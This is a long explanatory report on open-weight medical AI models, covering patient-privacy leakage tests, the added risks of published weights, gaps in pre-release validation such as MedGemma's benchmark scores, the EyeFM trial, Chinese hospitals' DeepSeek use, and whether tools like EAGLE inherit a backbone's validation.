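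To test whether a model was recalling one patient or inferring from general patterns, the researchers changed the patient's age and left the rest of the prompt alone. A model that had memorised one person should stop producing the diagnosis when the age no longer fits. In the two cases discussed in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, predictions stayed similar at neighbouring ages, which suggests the model was using general patterns. The method can detect memorisation. In an artificial model with a deliberately planted memory, changing one element of the prompt cut the output that revealed the memory from 100% of continuations to about 2.5%.

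The other tests also found little. Classifiers trained on the model's embeddings recovered the sensitive diagnoses barely better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. The team also tried to identify which of 10,000 records had been in the training data, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant. It found no memorised cases among patients aged 85 and over. Prompts with diagnoses that occurred only once in the data produced two worrying predictions, but the rare code in the prompt already revealed the condition, which was sedative dependence in one case and a mild manic episode in the other.

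These results are reassuring about only one model and one kind of attacker. The study did not measure what an attacker gains from having the weights, which allow unlimited queries, inspection of the model's internal values and further training. The results also don't carry over to images or free text. A later paper by some of the same researchers cites work published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026 as evidence that image generators can reproduce scans from their training data.

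That later paper, *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026), grades leaks on two scales. The first is what an attacker must already know, from nothing about the patient to information tied to that person, such as a medication list. The second is what the model reveals, from details that someone could link to a patient up to names and addresses. Leaks that need no prior knowledge call for the widest testing and the strictest access controls.

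The researchers apply the scales to six invented scenarios. In one, a user asks an image generator for an ordinary brain scan and receives a near-copy of a real patient's scan. In another, a hospital's writing assistant inserts one patient's name into another patient's notes. In a third, a researcher who holds a tissue slide from a known patient finds signs that a published pathology model was trained on it, which would reveal that the patient belonged to a breast cancer cohort.

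Only the slide scenario starts from published weights, and the researchers note that a hosted service could expose the same signals. The image generator could leak information through published weights or a hosted service, and the writing assistant never leaves the hospital. Grading the scenarios by how much patient-specific knowledge they require also takes judgement. In a fourth scenario, a user obtains a real patient's triage note by describing her age, hospital, month of visit and symptoms. The researchers classify this as requiring no patient-specific knowledge, although they say elsewhere that social media posts can be highly specific to one person.

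Tonekaboni and colleagues consider downloadable weights riskier than controlled access because people can probe, modify and redistribute them without oversight. The provider of a hosted model can limit queries, keep logs and filter answers. Filtering hides memorised text but doesn't remove it from the model, and someone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

The researchers add that large data breaches often give attackers a simpler route to the same information, and the record tests support this. An attacker who has 50 codes from someone's record has already stolen much of it, and the model then adds a guess about one more diagnosis, whereas a stolen hospital database contains the actual diagnosis and the patient's name.

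Publishing weights is a more serious risk when a hospital has fine-tuned the model on records that still contain names, or when patients withdraw their consent after training. If a model is only hosted, its developer can retrain it without those patients' records and retire the old version, but once the weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw the copies. De-identified records can still raise legal questions. Under the more common US method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Proof that a model reproduces records might mean the hospital no longer meets the second condition, although how the rule applies to models remains uncertain.

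### Use on patients without supervision

Nothing technical stops a person from running MedGemma on a relative's X-ray. Ollama starts the model with a single command, and the smallest compressed files fit on an ordinary laptop. Google's terms also cover copies, but someone who downloads a copy from a page that doesn't ask them to accept the terms may never read them. A fine-tuned version can also look more finished than it is. DeepRadiology's *medgemma1.5-CXR*, which its maker describes as a second attempt, writes chest X-ray reports in fixed fields with entries such as "Lungs are clear."

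None of these works documents a patient harmed by unsupervised use of an open model. However, the researchers who counted copies and licences did not trace any model into patient care, and the six privacy scenarios are illustrations. The lack of documented harm is weak evidence of safety, because the developer has no record when a clinic runs the weights on its own computer, and download counts do not distinguish a research group from a village clinic. CSET points out that oversight of open models depends on how open their users are. A clinic that skips validation has little reason to disclose it.

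Publishing a model's weights adds little to the risk of people getting unsupervised diagnoses, because hosted services such as Ant Group's health app already give medical advice to the public on a very large scale. It adds more risk when someone builds a product on the model. A hosted provider can cut off a customer who sells an untested diagnostic service, but Google cannot switch off a copy of MedGemma running on a company's own server. Google could sue over a breach of its terms if it learned of one.

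### How much harm does publication add?

The paper behind the Stanford article calls this difference marginal risk, the harm that open release adds to what closed models and existing technology already allow. It proposes that analysts assess this risk in six steps: naming the threat and who poses it, then describing the existing risk, the existing defences, the added risk, how easily new defences could reduce it, and the assumptions behind the answer. The paper applies these steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of risk and finds many of the studies incomplete.

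A criminal who wants to steal thousands of patients' identities gains almost nothing from a model like EHRMamba2, because a breached database contains more information and already includes names. A former partner or an insurer who has part of one person's record might learn more about that person from the model, since neither could easily obtain the whole database. De-identifying records before training protects against both threats, whether the model is open or hosted. Publishing the weights also lets anyone query the model without limits or logging. The largest uncertainty is how much patient information an attacker could extract with full access to the weights.

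On the evidence so far, the clearest added risk of public weights is the use of outdated or undocumented copies, a risk that hosted models don't have. A clinic may keep using a version with a known fault because it never received the warning, or choose a heavily compressed copy without knowing that nobody tested it. Users can reduce this risk by downloading from the original source and checking for new versions, but the clinics with the least technical help are the least likely to do so.

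CSET observes that many effects of open models are ambiguous or hard to measure, and that people interpret them according to what they already care about most. The Stanford group warned in 2024 that low marginal risk today does not rule out higher risk later, as models and defences change. A developer hosting a model trained on patient records can retest it each year and withdraw it if a new extraction method succeeds. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the developer has to judge before release how well the model will resist methods not yet invented, for as long as the patients in its training data could be harmed.

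## What has been tested before a model is released?

A developer can't recall published weights, so the tests it runs before release matter more than they would for a hosted model. Most developers of biomedical foundation models test them on existing collections of labelled cases. Far fewer test them at hospitals that supplied no training data, and randomised trials, the standard test for a new drug, are rarer still.

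### From benchmark scores to patients' health

Evidence for a diagnostic tool builds up in steps. The table lists them from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Step | What the team does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Scores the model on a published set of labelled cases | Whether the model can do the task at all, and how it ranks against others | Whether the score holds at a particular hospital |
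| External validation | Uses past cases from institutions that supplied no training data | Whether accuracy holds up with other scanners and patients | How the tool performs on live, unselected cases |
| Silent deployment | Runs the tool on live patients without showing its output to those treating them | Accuracy at the real rate of disease, with the missing and poor-quality data of daily work | What doctors do with the output |
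| Prospective study | Gives doctors the output and follows patients under a plan fixed in advance | Whether decisions change, and which errors appear in use | Whether the tool caused the change |
| Randomised trial | Assigns patients or doctors by chance to work with or without the tool | Whether the tool changed the outcome that the team measured | Other hospitals, and outcomes that nobody measured |
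| Effect on patients | Measures health, such as survival or eyesight, ideally in a randomised trial | Whether patients are better off | Whether the benefit lasts as scanners, staff and software change |

The collapsed-lung tool from the earlier example shows why the steps can give different results. Collapsed lungs are much rarer among emergency patients than in the hospital's test set, so only about one flag in twelve would be right during silent deployment. Staff would learn this before anyone's care depended on the tool. A prospective study could then show whether radiologists still look at flagged films first after weeks of false alarms. A randomised trial might show that they spot more collapsed lungs with the tool, but patients still might not benefit, because small collapses often heal without treatment and a flag can lead to an unnecessary chest drain.

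Later steps don't replace earlier ones. For example, a randomised trial at one hospital can't show that the tool works at another. Developers can take the first two steps before release because those steps require only stored data. From silent deployment onward, a team needs a finished tool and a hospital willing to run it.

### How far most models have got

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 models. They looked for tests of robustness, meaning how well performance holds up under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. They found that:

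- 31.4% of the models had no robustness test at all.
- 33.3% had similar scores on several data sets, which the developers offered as evidence of robustness.
- 9.8% had a test on data from external sites.
- 5.9% had a test on deliberately shifted data, and 3.9% on synthetic data.

These percentages fit a sample of 51 models, which would mean that only five were tested at external sites. Xian and colleagues don't accept similar scores on several data sets as a guarantee, because developers generally don't know how the data sets are related. Two data sets might share a scanner type or labelling software, for instance. The count covers only tests that developers reported, so it may miss some they kept private.

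A year later, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beihang University reached a similar conclusion about medical imaging. Most of the evidence still comes from public benchmarks, data from past patients and controlled settings, according to *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), TranSpread's press release about their review. They add that a foundation model may do worse than a single-purpose system in a clearly defined clinical setting.

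The review also warns that large data sets can be misleading, because millions of image patches may come from far fewer patients. The same problem affects test sets. One benchmark in the *MedGemma Technical Report* has 4,377 questions about the health records of only 19 simulated patients. Another, AfriMed-QA, has only 25 questions, so the small MedGemma's score rose from 52% to 56% in the next version with one more correct answer.

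Evaluations of models that read clinical notes also have gaps. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical Foundation Models*, González Zazueta, López Covarrubias and colleagues (2026) scored 16 studies on six criteria, and none fully met all six. Meeting all six is a demanding standard, since one criterion is methodological innovation, which a sound evaluation doesn't need. A more worrying gap is that the studies covered clinical performance and safety less consistently than technical matters.

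Google's testing of MedGemma went slightly beyond benchmarks. A radiologist compared 306 of the model's chest X-ray reports with the original reports and judged that 81% would have led to the same clinical decision or a better one. The radiologist worked alone and knew which reports came from the model, and the cases were old, so the test is weaker evidence than a study in a working clinic.

### One model, four chest X-ray scores

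A developer's own scores can be hard to interpret. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate conditions. The 4-billion-parameter model scores 88.9 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston that Google also used in training. It scores 48.1 on CheXpert, from Stanford, and 50.1 on CXR14, from the US National Institutes of Health, neither of which Google used in training. A reader might conclude that the model loses almost half its accuracy outside Boston.

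The technical report, however, includes a second MIMIC-CXR test set that Google left out of the card. The same model scores 40.5 on that set. The table adds other models' results from the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | MIMIC-CXR, labels checked by radiologists | MIMIC-CXR, original labels | CheXpert | CXR14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1 4B | 88.9 | 40.5 | 48.1 | 50.1 |
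| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 89.5 | 41.5 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, the general model behind both | 81.2 | 26.7 | 32.6 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B, Alibaba's general model | 78.5 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google's large closed model | 85.0 | 39.4 | 51.2 | 46.9 |

Every model scores more than twice as high on the first MIMIC-CXR set as on the second. Both sets come from the same hospital, so poor transfer between hospitals can't explain the gap. The sets differ in their cases and labelling rules. Radiologists checked the labels for the 1,532 cases in the first set, and Google left out any condition that was uncertain or that the original report didn't mention. The second set has 2,461 cases with the labels that came with MIMIC-CXR, and it counts uncertain and unmentioned conditions as absent.

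These rules matter because F1 depends on how common a condition is among the test cases. Radiologists often don't mention a condition they don't see, so leaving out unmentioned conditions probably removes mostly healthy cases. F1 can be calculated from counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. If 700 of 1,000 films show the condition, it makes 560 correct flags and 60 false alarms and misses 140 cases, so its F1 is 1,120 / 1,320, or 0.85. If only 100 films show the condition, it makes 80 correct flags and 180 false alarms and misses 20 cases, so its F1 is 160 / 360, or 0.44. The F1 falls by about half even though the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both tests.

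The two outside sets also differ from the first in their labels or the conditions they cover. CheXpert has 668 cases and covers the same five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, but uses its original labels. CXR14 has labels that radiologists checked, but for three different conditions: lung opacity, collapsed lung and fracture. Fractures are especially hard to detect. When Google tested MedSigLIP, the image encoder behind MedGemma, without further training, it reached an AUROC of 0.708 for fractures and 0.914 for fluid around the lungs.

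The scores therefore can't show how much of the 40-point gap comes from transfer. MedGemma did better on both sets from outside Boston than on the second Boston set, and its lead over Gemma 3 was larger on the outside sets (15.5 and 18.1 points) than on the Boston sets (7.7 and 13.8). Results for an earlier Google model, Med-Gemini, give some sign of a transfer problem. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Yang, Xu, Sellergren and colleagues, 2024), the medically trained Med-Gemini beat the general Gemini Ultra on most conditions in MIMIC-CXR, but its results on CheXpert and CXR14 were mixed.

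To measure transfer, Google could have had the same radiologists label films from both hospitals for the same conditions and by the same rules. It could then have reported sensitivity and specificity, which, unlike F1, do not depend directly on how common a condition is. Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on another 605,732 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital system, and its scores on outside films barely changed, although Google had kept the image encoder frozen.

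### When the model has seen the test

Google tested MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR films that it had kept out of training, so the score reflects performance on new films from a hospital already represented in the training data. Contamination is a separate problem in which the training data include test cases or closely related cases, so a model can score well through memorization. Google warns of this risk in the model card and advises developers to validate MedGemma on non-public data.

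Contamination occurs when test data, whether text or images, ends up in a model's training data. Google trained the Gemma models on a very large body of text that may include published benchmarks and their answers. Newer models tend to score higher on old medical benchmarks, and Google's team acknowledges that leaked test data may be part of the reason. VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, originally had some of the same images in its training and test sets, with different questions attached, so Google made its own split to avoid the overlap.

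A benchmark can also become less informative without any leak of test data. The first 4B MedGemma scored 67.6% on EHRQA, the benchmark with 19 simulated patients, without having trained on it. Google then added EHRQA's training questions to MedGemma 1.5's training data, and the score rose to 89.6%. The abstract of the MedGemma 1.5 report presents this 22-point gain as an improvement in clinical knowledge and reasoning. The test patients were still new to the model, but their records came from the same simulator as the training records and the questions followed the same templates, so the gain may not carry over to a hospital with messier records.

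Outsiders can rarely rule out contamination because they don't have the full list of training data. A hospital can largely avoid the problem by testing the model on its own recent, unpublished films. If it uses a well-known public data set instead, the model may have been trained on the same data.

### The EyeFM trial

One eye-care model, EyeFM, has been tested in a randomised trial. Wu, Qian and colleagues published the results in *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2025). They had pretrained EyeFM on 14.5 million eye images of five types, paired with clinical text.

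The EyeFM team tested its model in three stages. It first compared EyeFM with other models on past cases. Then 44 ophthalmologists in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa tried EyeFM as a copilot, which assists while the doctor decides. Finally, the team ran a trial at a single centre in China, screening people at high risk of retinal disease. It divided 668 participants among 16 ophthalmologists, eight working with EyeFM and eight without.

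| Outcome | With EyeFM | Without EyeFM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| Patient followed self-management advice | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patient followed referral advice | 33.7% | 20.2% |

In a trial, doctors using the eye model EyeFM made about one more correct diagnosis for every six people screened and wrote each report about a minute faster, according to AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*. The article summarizes a review that calls this trial the strongest evidence for any eye model.

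The result is strong evidence for one way of using EyeFM. Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026) point out in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* that the trial took place at one centre with mostly middle-aged participants, covered mainly common retinal diseases and did not measure long-term eyesight. With only eight doctors in each group, a few unusually skilled or weak ones could also have shifted the averages. A second trial with more doctors would therefore add more evidence than enrolling more patients at the same centre.

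The trial compared ophthalmologists using EyeFM with ophthalmologists working without it, so it doesn't show whether a cheaper single-purpose tool would have helped as much. It also doesn't show what would happen in a clinic with no ophthalmologist to check the output. A better diagnosis may not lead to better health, since even in the EyeFM group, two-thirds of patients did not follow the advice to see a specialist.

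### Adoption ahead of evidence

Many hospitals have adopted models without waiting for trials. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a general open-weight language model that hospitals could run cheaply on their own servers. The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025) reported that at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis and medical decision support by early March. It also reported a warning from Chinese medical researchers, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, that the models' plausible but false answers could lead to "substantial clinical risk". The researchers also argued that adoption had outpaced regulatory oversight, according to The Wire China.

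*DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) reports a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. That figure measures how much work staff got through, not whether patients received the right diagnosis.

*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared hospitals' adoption of DeepSeek with the evidence. The team searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 deployments at 48 of them. The first dated from 10 February, and 37 were in place within a month. Hospitals intended 35 of the 58 to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatments.

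Only 21 of the 58 hospital announcements about using DeepSeek clearly mentioned a test before use. Thirteen gave results, and none explained in detail how the hospital did the test. In 32 cases, the hospital didn't state which version of DeepSeek it was using, so outsiders couldn't repeat a test.

Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, and none tested a model that a hospital had installed. Thirteen of the studies identified inappropriate recommendations as a risk, but only one of the 58 hospital announcements did. Jiang and colleagues also cite a review by Bedi and colleagues, which found that only 5% of 519 health care evaluations of earlier language models had used real patient data.

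Hospitals may have run tests that they never announced, so these figures may understate how much testing was done. But a doctor at another hospital can't learn from an unpublished test. The sample consists of China's leading hospitals, which probably have more staff able to test a model than smaller hospitals do.

More recently, Ant Group published the weights of LingSante-3.1-flash when its consumer health app was already using it, so outside researchers could not examine the weights before the public began using the model.

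### Uses the developer doesn't know about

Developers can reasonably reply that they can't validate uses they don't know of. A trial needs a particular group of patients, a decision threshold and a doctor who acts on the result, and the developer of a general backbone has chosen none of these. Google's model card leaves validation to the developers who adapt MedGemma, and Google could not run a trial for every model derived from it. The hospitals themselves decided to use DeepSeek, a general model, for diagnosis.

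This reply is convincing for silent deployment and everything after it, but weaker for benchmarks and external validation. Google knew that people would use MedGemma on chest X-rays, because it trained the model on them and published the scores. It could still have put the score of 40.5 in the model card and given sensitivity and specificity for each condition and hospital without knowing who would download the model. Xian and colleagues go further and propose listing the likely failures to test for each task.

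The developer knows what went into training, so it is in the best position to judge whether a public data set is a fair test. The adapter can judge whether a published result applies to its own patients, scanners and threshold. If the developer doesn't publish the details of its training data, the adapter can't make up for this by testing more carefully on public collections.

The Chinese review of imaging models suggests that developers should aim at limited tasks that a doctor can check, such as sorting urgent scans or drafting reports. Developers would then have a known use to test, as Wu and colleagues did when they tested EyeFM as a copilot for ophthalmologists. But a narrower purpose weakens one reason for releasing a general backbone, which is that other people will find uses its developer never considered.

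## Can a tool inherit the validation of the model it is built on?

Earlier tests of a foundation model can't show that a diagnostic tool built on it diagnoses correctly, because the company building the tool adds parts that the earlier testers never saw and offers the tool for patients they never examined. Those tests can still reveal faults in the model and save the company some work.

### The case for a tested backbone

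*How Foundation Models Can Advance AI in Healthcare* (Stanford HAI, 2022) reports that a model for a single clinical task can cost more than $200,000 to develop, deploy and maintain. It proposes building models for many tasks on a shared backbone to spread the cost of prototyping, validation and deployment. It adds that sharing a model lets more people look for its biases and other flaws.

A widely used backbone may also be safer than a new one, because dozens of groups may have tried it on different scanners and diseases and published its faults. If a company trains its own network on a few hundred films, it may be the only group that ever tests that network. Software engineers prefer an established encryption library to newly written code for the same reason.

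Some results support this view. The Stanford researchers found that tools adapted from CLMBR, their backbone for health records, lost accuracy more slowly over time on tasks such as predicting admission to intensive care. De Almeida and colleagues write that image foundation models typically do well on outside data and are less affected by bias and other familiar faults than older models trained only on labelled images.

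These are general tendencies, but a hospital needs to know how a particular tool will perform on its own patients. MedTech Dive reports that Aidoc, which makes software for prioritising scans, claims foundation models let it develop more accurate tools faster. Experts told MedTech Dive that accuracy depends on how a developer builds each tool. One of them, Paschali of Stanford, said a foundation model with no further training may do worse than a more specific tool.

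### Backbone, head and threshold

A simple diagnostic tool has three parts, and it flags a film x when

g(f(x)) ≥ τ

Here f is the backbone, g is the task head that turns the embedding into a score, and τ is the decision threshold. In the earlier collapsed-lung example, f is MedSigLIP, g is the hospital's probe and τ is 0.3.

If the hospital leaves the backbone unchanged, f is the same function that the developer tested. Any information that f loses is lost to every tool built on it. If f gives the same embedding to a film with a very small collapsed lung and to a normal film, no head can tell them apart, however many labelled cases the hospital collects.

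Good results carry over less reliably. MedSigLIP's high AUROC for fluid around the lungs shows that its embeddings contain information about fluid, but not that they contain enough information about collapsed lungs, or that the hospital's probe has learned to use that information from 400 films.

Embeddings can also carry unwanted traces of the hospital, scanner or stain. *HERO* (2026), which presents a backbone for pathology, points out that every model built on such embeddings inherits those traces. Current tests check for them in small tiles cut from a slide. *HERO* notes that nobody has yet measured how robust whole-slide predictions are across institutions on real clinical tasks.

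Fine-tuning changes f itself, so even the published results on robustness may no longer apply.

A classifier's threshold needs its own test, as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) showed in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They studied 133 classifiers, each a linear probe on one of 13 public backbones. They set each probe's threshold to catch 80% of positive cases in a validation set and used it for every patient. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the RAD-DINO probe for that condition wrongly flagged 34% of films from Asian patients but only 11% of films from Hispanic or Latino patients.

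That comparison mixes hospitals, because all the Hispanic or Latino patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford. The team repeated the test within each hospital. In Boston, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the 117 chest X-ray probes, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 films. At Stanford, the rates differed significantly for 54 probes, with a median gap of 6.

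AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups for any probe at either hospital, although the smaller groups were too small to rule out moderate differences. Reporting only AUROC would therefore have hidden the gap in false alarms. Changing the backbone did not remove the gap, which appeared even with a randomly initialised network.

### A limit on the error in a new hospital

Learning theory offers a way to reason about a classifier's error in a place where nobody has tested it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on this error. For the collapsed-lung tool, the "source" is the hospital that supplied the training films, the "target" is a new hospital, and the classifiers are all the probes and thresholds that could sit on top of MedSigLIP. In simplified form, the result is

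target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

- **Target error** is the share of films that the tool gets wrong at the new hospital.
- **Source error** is the share that the same tool gets wrong at the first hospital.
- **d** measures the distance between the two hospitals' films, as far as probes can detect it. Take any two probes and note how often they disagree at each hospital. d is twice the largest gap between the two disagreement rates that any pair of probes can produce. If films from both hospitals have similar embeddings, d is small.
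- **λ** is the error of the best joint classifier, the single probe with the lowest combined error at the two hospitals. It is the sum of that probe's two error rates. λ is large if no single probe works well in both places, for example because their radiologists define a collapsed lung differently.

Suppose the tool's source error is 8%, half of d is 15 percentage points and λ is 5 points. The tool's error at the new hospital is then at most 28%, though it could be much lower.

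Google can't know d or λ when it releases MedSigLIP. Estimating d requires films from the new hospital, with or without labels. λ depends on the correct diagnoses for those films, for a task that Google may not have anticipated. Google knows the source error only for probes it trained itself.

The new hospital is in a better position. If it can get films from the source, it can estimate d by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' films apart. It needs labelled cases of its own to estimate λ, but with those it can measure the tool's error directly, without the formula.

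A good backbone could reduce both terms. It might give similar embeddings to films from different scanners, and separate diseases clearly enough for one simple probe to work everywhere. This is the best theoretical argument for reusing a backbone, but a local test has to establish whether it holds for a particular hospital and disease.

The formula can't provide a guarantee that would replace that test. The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating d from a limited number of films. For probes on 1,152-number embeddings, with 10,000 unlabelled films from each hospital and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 6, which is too large to be informative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The formula is mainly useful for identifying what can go wrong.

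It also counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equal errors. If 2% of patients have a condition, a tool that never flags anyone has an error rate of only 2%.

### The same tool at two levels of prevalence

As the collapsed-lung example showed, how often a flag is right depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both a specialist clinic, where 30% of patients have the disease, and a screening clinic, where 2% do. Each clinic has 1,000 patients.

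| | 30% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 18 |
| False alarms | 70 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 2 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 79% | 16% |
| Chance that an unflagged patient is healthy | 95% | 99.8% |

The chance that a flag is right, called the positive predictive value, is

sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

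The developer's tests can at best provide sensitivity and specificity, while prevalence depends on the clinic. A doctor in the specialist clinic could reasonably act on a flag, but a doctor who did the same in the screening clinic would be wrong five times out of six.

The screening clinic could raise the threshold. If that lowered sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 99%, 14 of about 24 flags would be correct, but the tool would miss 6 of the 20 patients with the disease instead of 2. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous the disease is and what happens to people after a false alarm, so the backbone's developer can't make that choice for the clinic.

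*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) tested the effect of prevalence on 30 medical classification tasks. Ignoring a change in prevalence could seriously distort the choice of threshold, the estimate of performance and calibration (how well scores match actual risk). The study's partial remedy is to estimate the new clinic's prevalence from its data and adjust the classifier without new labels. The clinic still has to supply that data, because the backbone's published results aren't enough to make the adjustment.

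### What a tool maker can reuse

The table shows which kinds of evidence about a backbone a tool maker can rely on.

| Evidence | Does it carry over? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | Yes | The developer's list may be incomplete |
| Software quality, such as stable output | Yes | Only for the same file, with images prepared in the same way |
| Known faults | Yes, as warnings | The new head may make a fault better or worse |
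| Robustness of the embeddings to a change of scanner | Partly | Only for the scanners tested, and only if the backbone is unchanged |
| Accuracy for a new use | No | Depends on the head and the patients |
| Decision threshold | No | Depends on prevalence and the cost of each kind of error |
| Benefit to patients | No | Depends on what doctors do with the result |

Knowing which data a foundation model was trained on can improve the testing of tools built on it. RAD-DINO's developers released a list of the images they used for pretraining. Lotfinia and colleagues compared this list with their 125,992 chest X-ray test images and found 114,625 of them on it. They therefore repeated their main statistical tests without RAD-DINO and another backbone trained on overlapping data.

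St John Lynch argues that a device maker needs competent, independent people to check a pretrained model for bias, and asks what information outside suppliers should pass on to industry and regulators. In the US, a supplier can give the regulator confidential information in a master file, which a device maker can then refer to.

A manufacturer still has to show that its finished tool works. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a DeepHealth tool that helps doctors find abnormalities such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. DeepHealth describes it as one of the first such tools built from a foundation model. The clearance doesn't cover other tools that DeepHealth or anyone else might build on the same model.

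Researchers who adapt a backbone seldom publish external validation or calibration results for the adapted model, which it can't inherit from the backbone. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies published up to August 2026. They confirmed independent external validation in 173 (24.5%), and only 10 (1.4%) reported on calibration or uncertainty. The review mostly excluded simple probes on unchanged backbones, so it mainly covers altered models, to which the developer's original tests apply least.

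### EAGLE, a tool that earned its own evidence

Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did most of the testing that a tool still needs after its backbone has been tested. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, they describe building EAGLE, which predicts whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the *EGFR* gene. Patients whose tumours have the mutation do better on targeted drugs than on standard first treatments, so doctors usually wait for the mutation test result before choosing a therapy.

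Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks, so many hospitals run a rapid test first. That test uses up tissue from a tiny biopsy and sometimes leaves too little for sequencing. EAGLE needs only a digital image of the stained slide that pathologists already make. The team hoped to use it to decide which patients could skip the rapid test.

The team built EAGLE from Prov-GigaPath, an open pathology backbone with 1.1 billion parameters that divides a slide into small patches and produces an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each. They added a component that combines the patch embeddings and a classifier that scores the slide, then trained all three parts together on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. EAGLE's backbone therefore differs from the published Prov-GigaPath.

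The team then tested EAGLE on other patients, comparing its scores with the results of genetic sequencing.

| Test | Slides | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, past cases | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 294, most scanned on three machines | 0.870 to 0.884 |
| Sahlgrenska, Sweden | 95 | 0.772 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection | 519 | 0.860 |
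| Memorial Sloan Kettering, cases for setting thresholds | 765 | 0.853 |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, silent trial | 197 | 0.890 |

The paper's main external result, an AUROC of 0.870 on 1,484 slides, includes most of the Mount Sinai slides three times, once for each scanner. The two European hospitals had the lowest scores, but these are uncertain because each hospital had fewer than 100 slides. In past cases at Memorial Sloan Kettering, EAGLE reached an AUROC of 0.90 on samples from the original lung tumour and 0.75 on samples from places where the cancer had spread. The team therefore limited the silent trial to original tumours, which explains why the trial's AUROC is higher than the overall score on past cases.

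The team used a separate group of local patients to set two cut-offs for EAGLE's scores. Patients who scored below the lower one would count as negative, patients above the upper one would count as positive, and only those in between would have the rapid test. The team then compared three pairs of cut-offs, looking for pairs that saved tests without making the whole process less reliable than the rapid test alone.

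The silent trial ran on new slides from May to August 2024. With the strictest cut-offs, 18% of patients could have skipped the rapid test; the team had predicted 25%. With the loosest, 43% could have skipped it, as predicted, and 96.3% of negative results and 98.4% of positive results were correct. EAGLE's median time to a result was 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test.

Prov-GigaPath's published results did not replace any of these steps. Campanella and colleagues credit the backbone with EAGLE's ability to work across hospitals, and it may have helped, but their evidence is weak because they compare EAGLE with an older network on different data. The trial took place at the hospital that supplied the training slides. Nobody has yet shown that patients do better when doctors use EAGLE, which the team says would require a trial in which the predictions guide treatment.

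The team published EAGLE's weights and code so that other laboratories could calibrate and test it. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) tested it on two new groups of patients in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*. EAGLE's AUROC was 0.83 for 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 0.81 for 339 patients in a European study.

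Performance in the Boston data was also weaker in some groups than overall. The AUROC was 0.68 for Asian patients and 0.66 for samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs. *EGFR* mutations were much more common among the Asian patients, so the researchers compared groups with matched prevalence. The gap remained, with an AUROC of 0.67 for Asian patients and 0.83 for European patients. The data included only a modest number of Asian patients, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

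Rakaee and colleagues also used cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.95, which differ from the original team's. With these, 57% of patients could have skipped the rapid test, but the process found only 84% of the mutations, compared with 92% for the rapid test alone at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The two hospitals' patients differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a hospital should check the cut-offs on its own patients even when it adopts a finished, well-tested tool.

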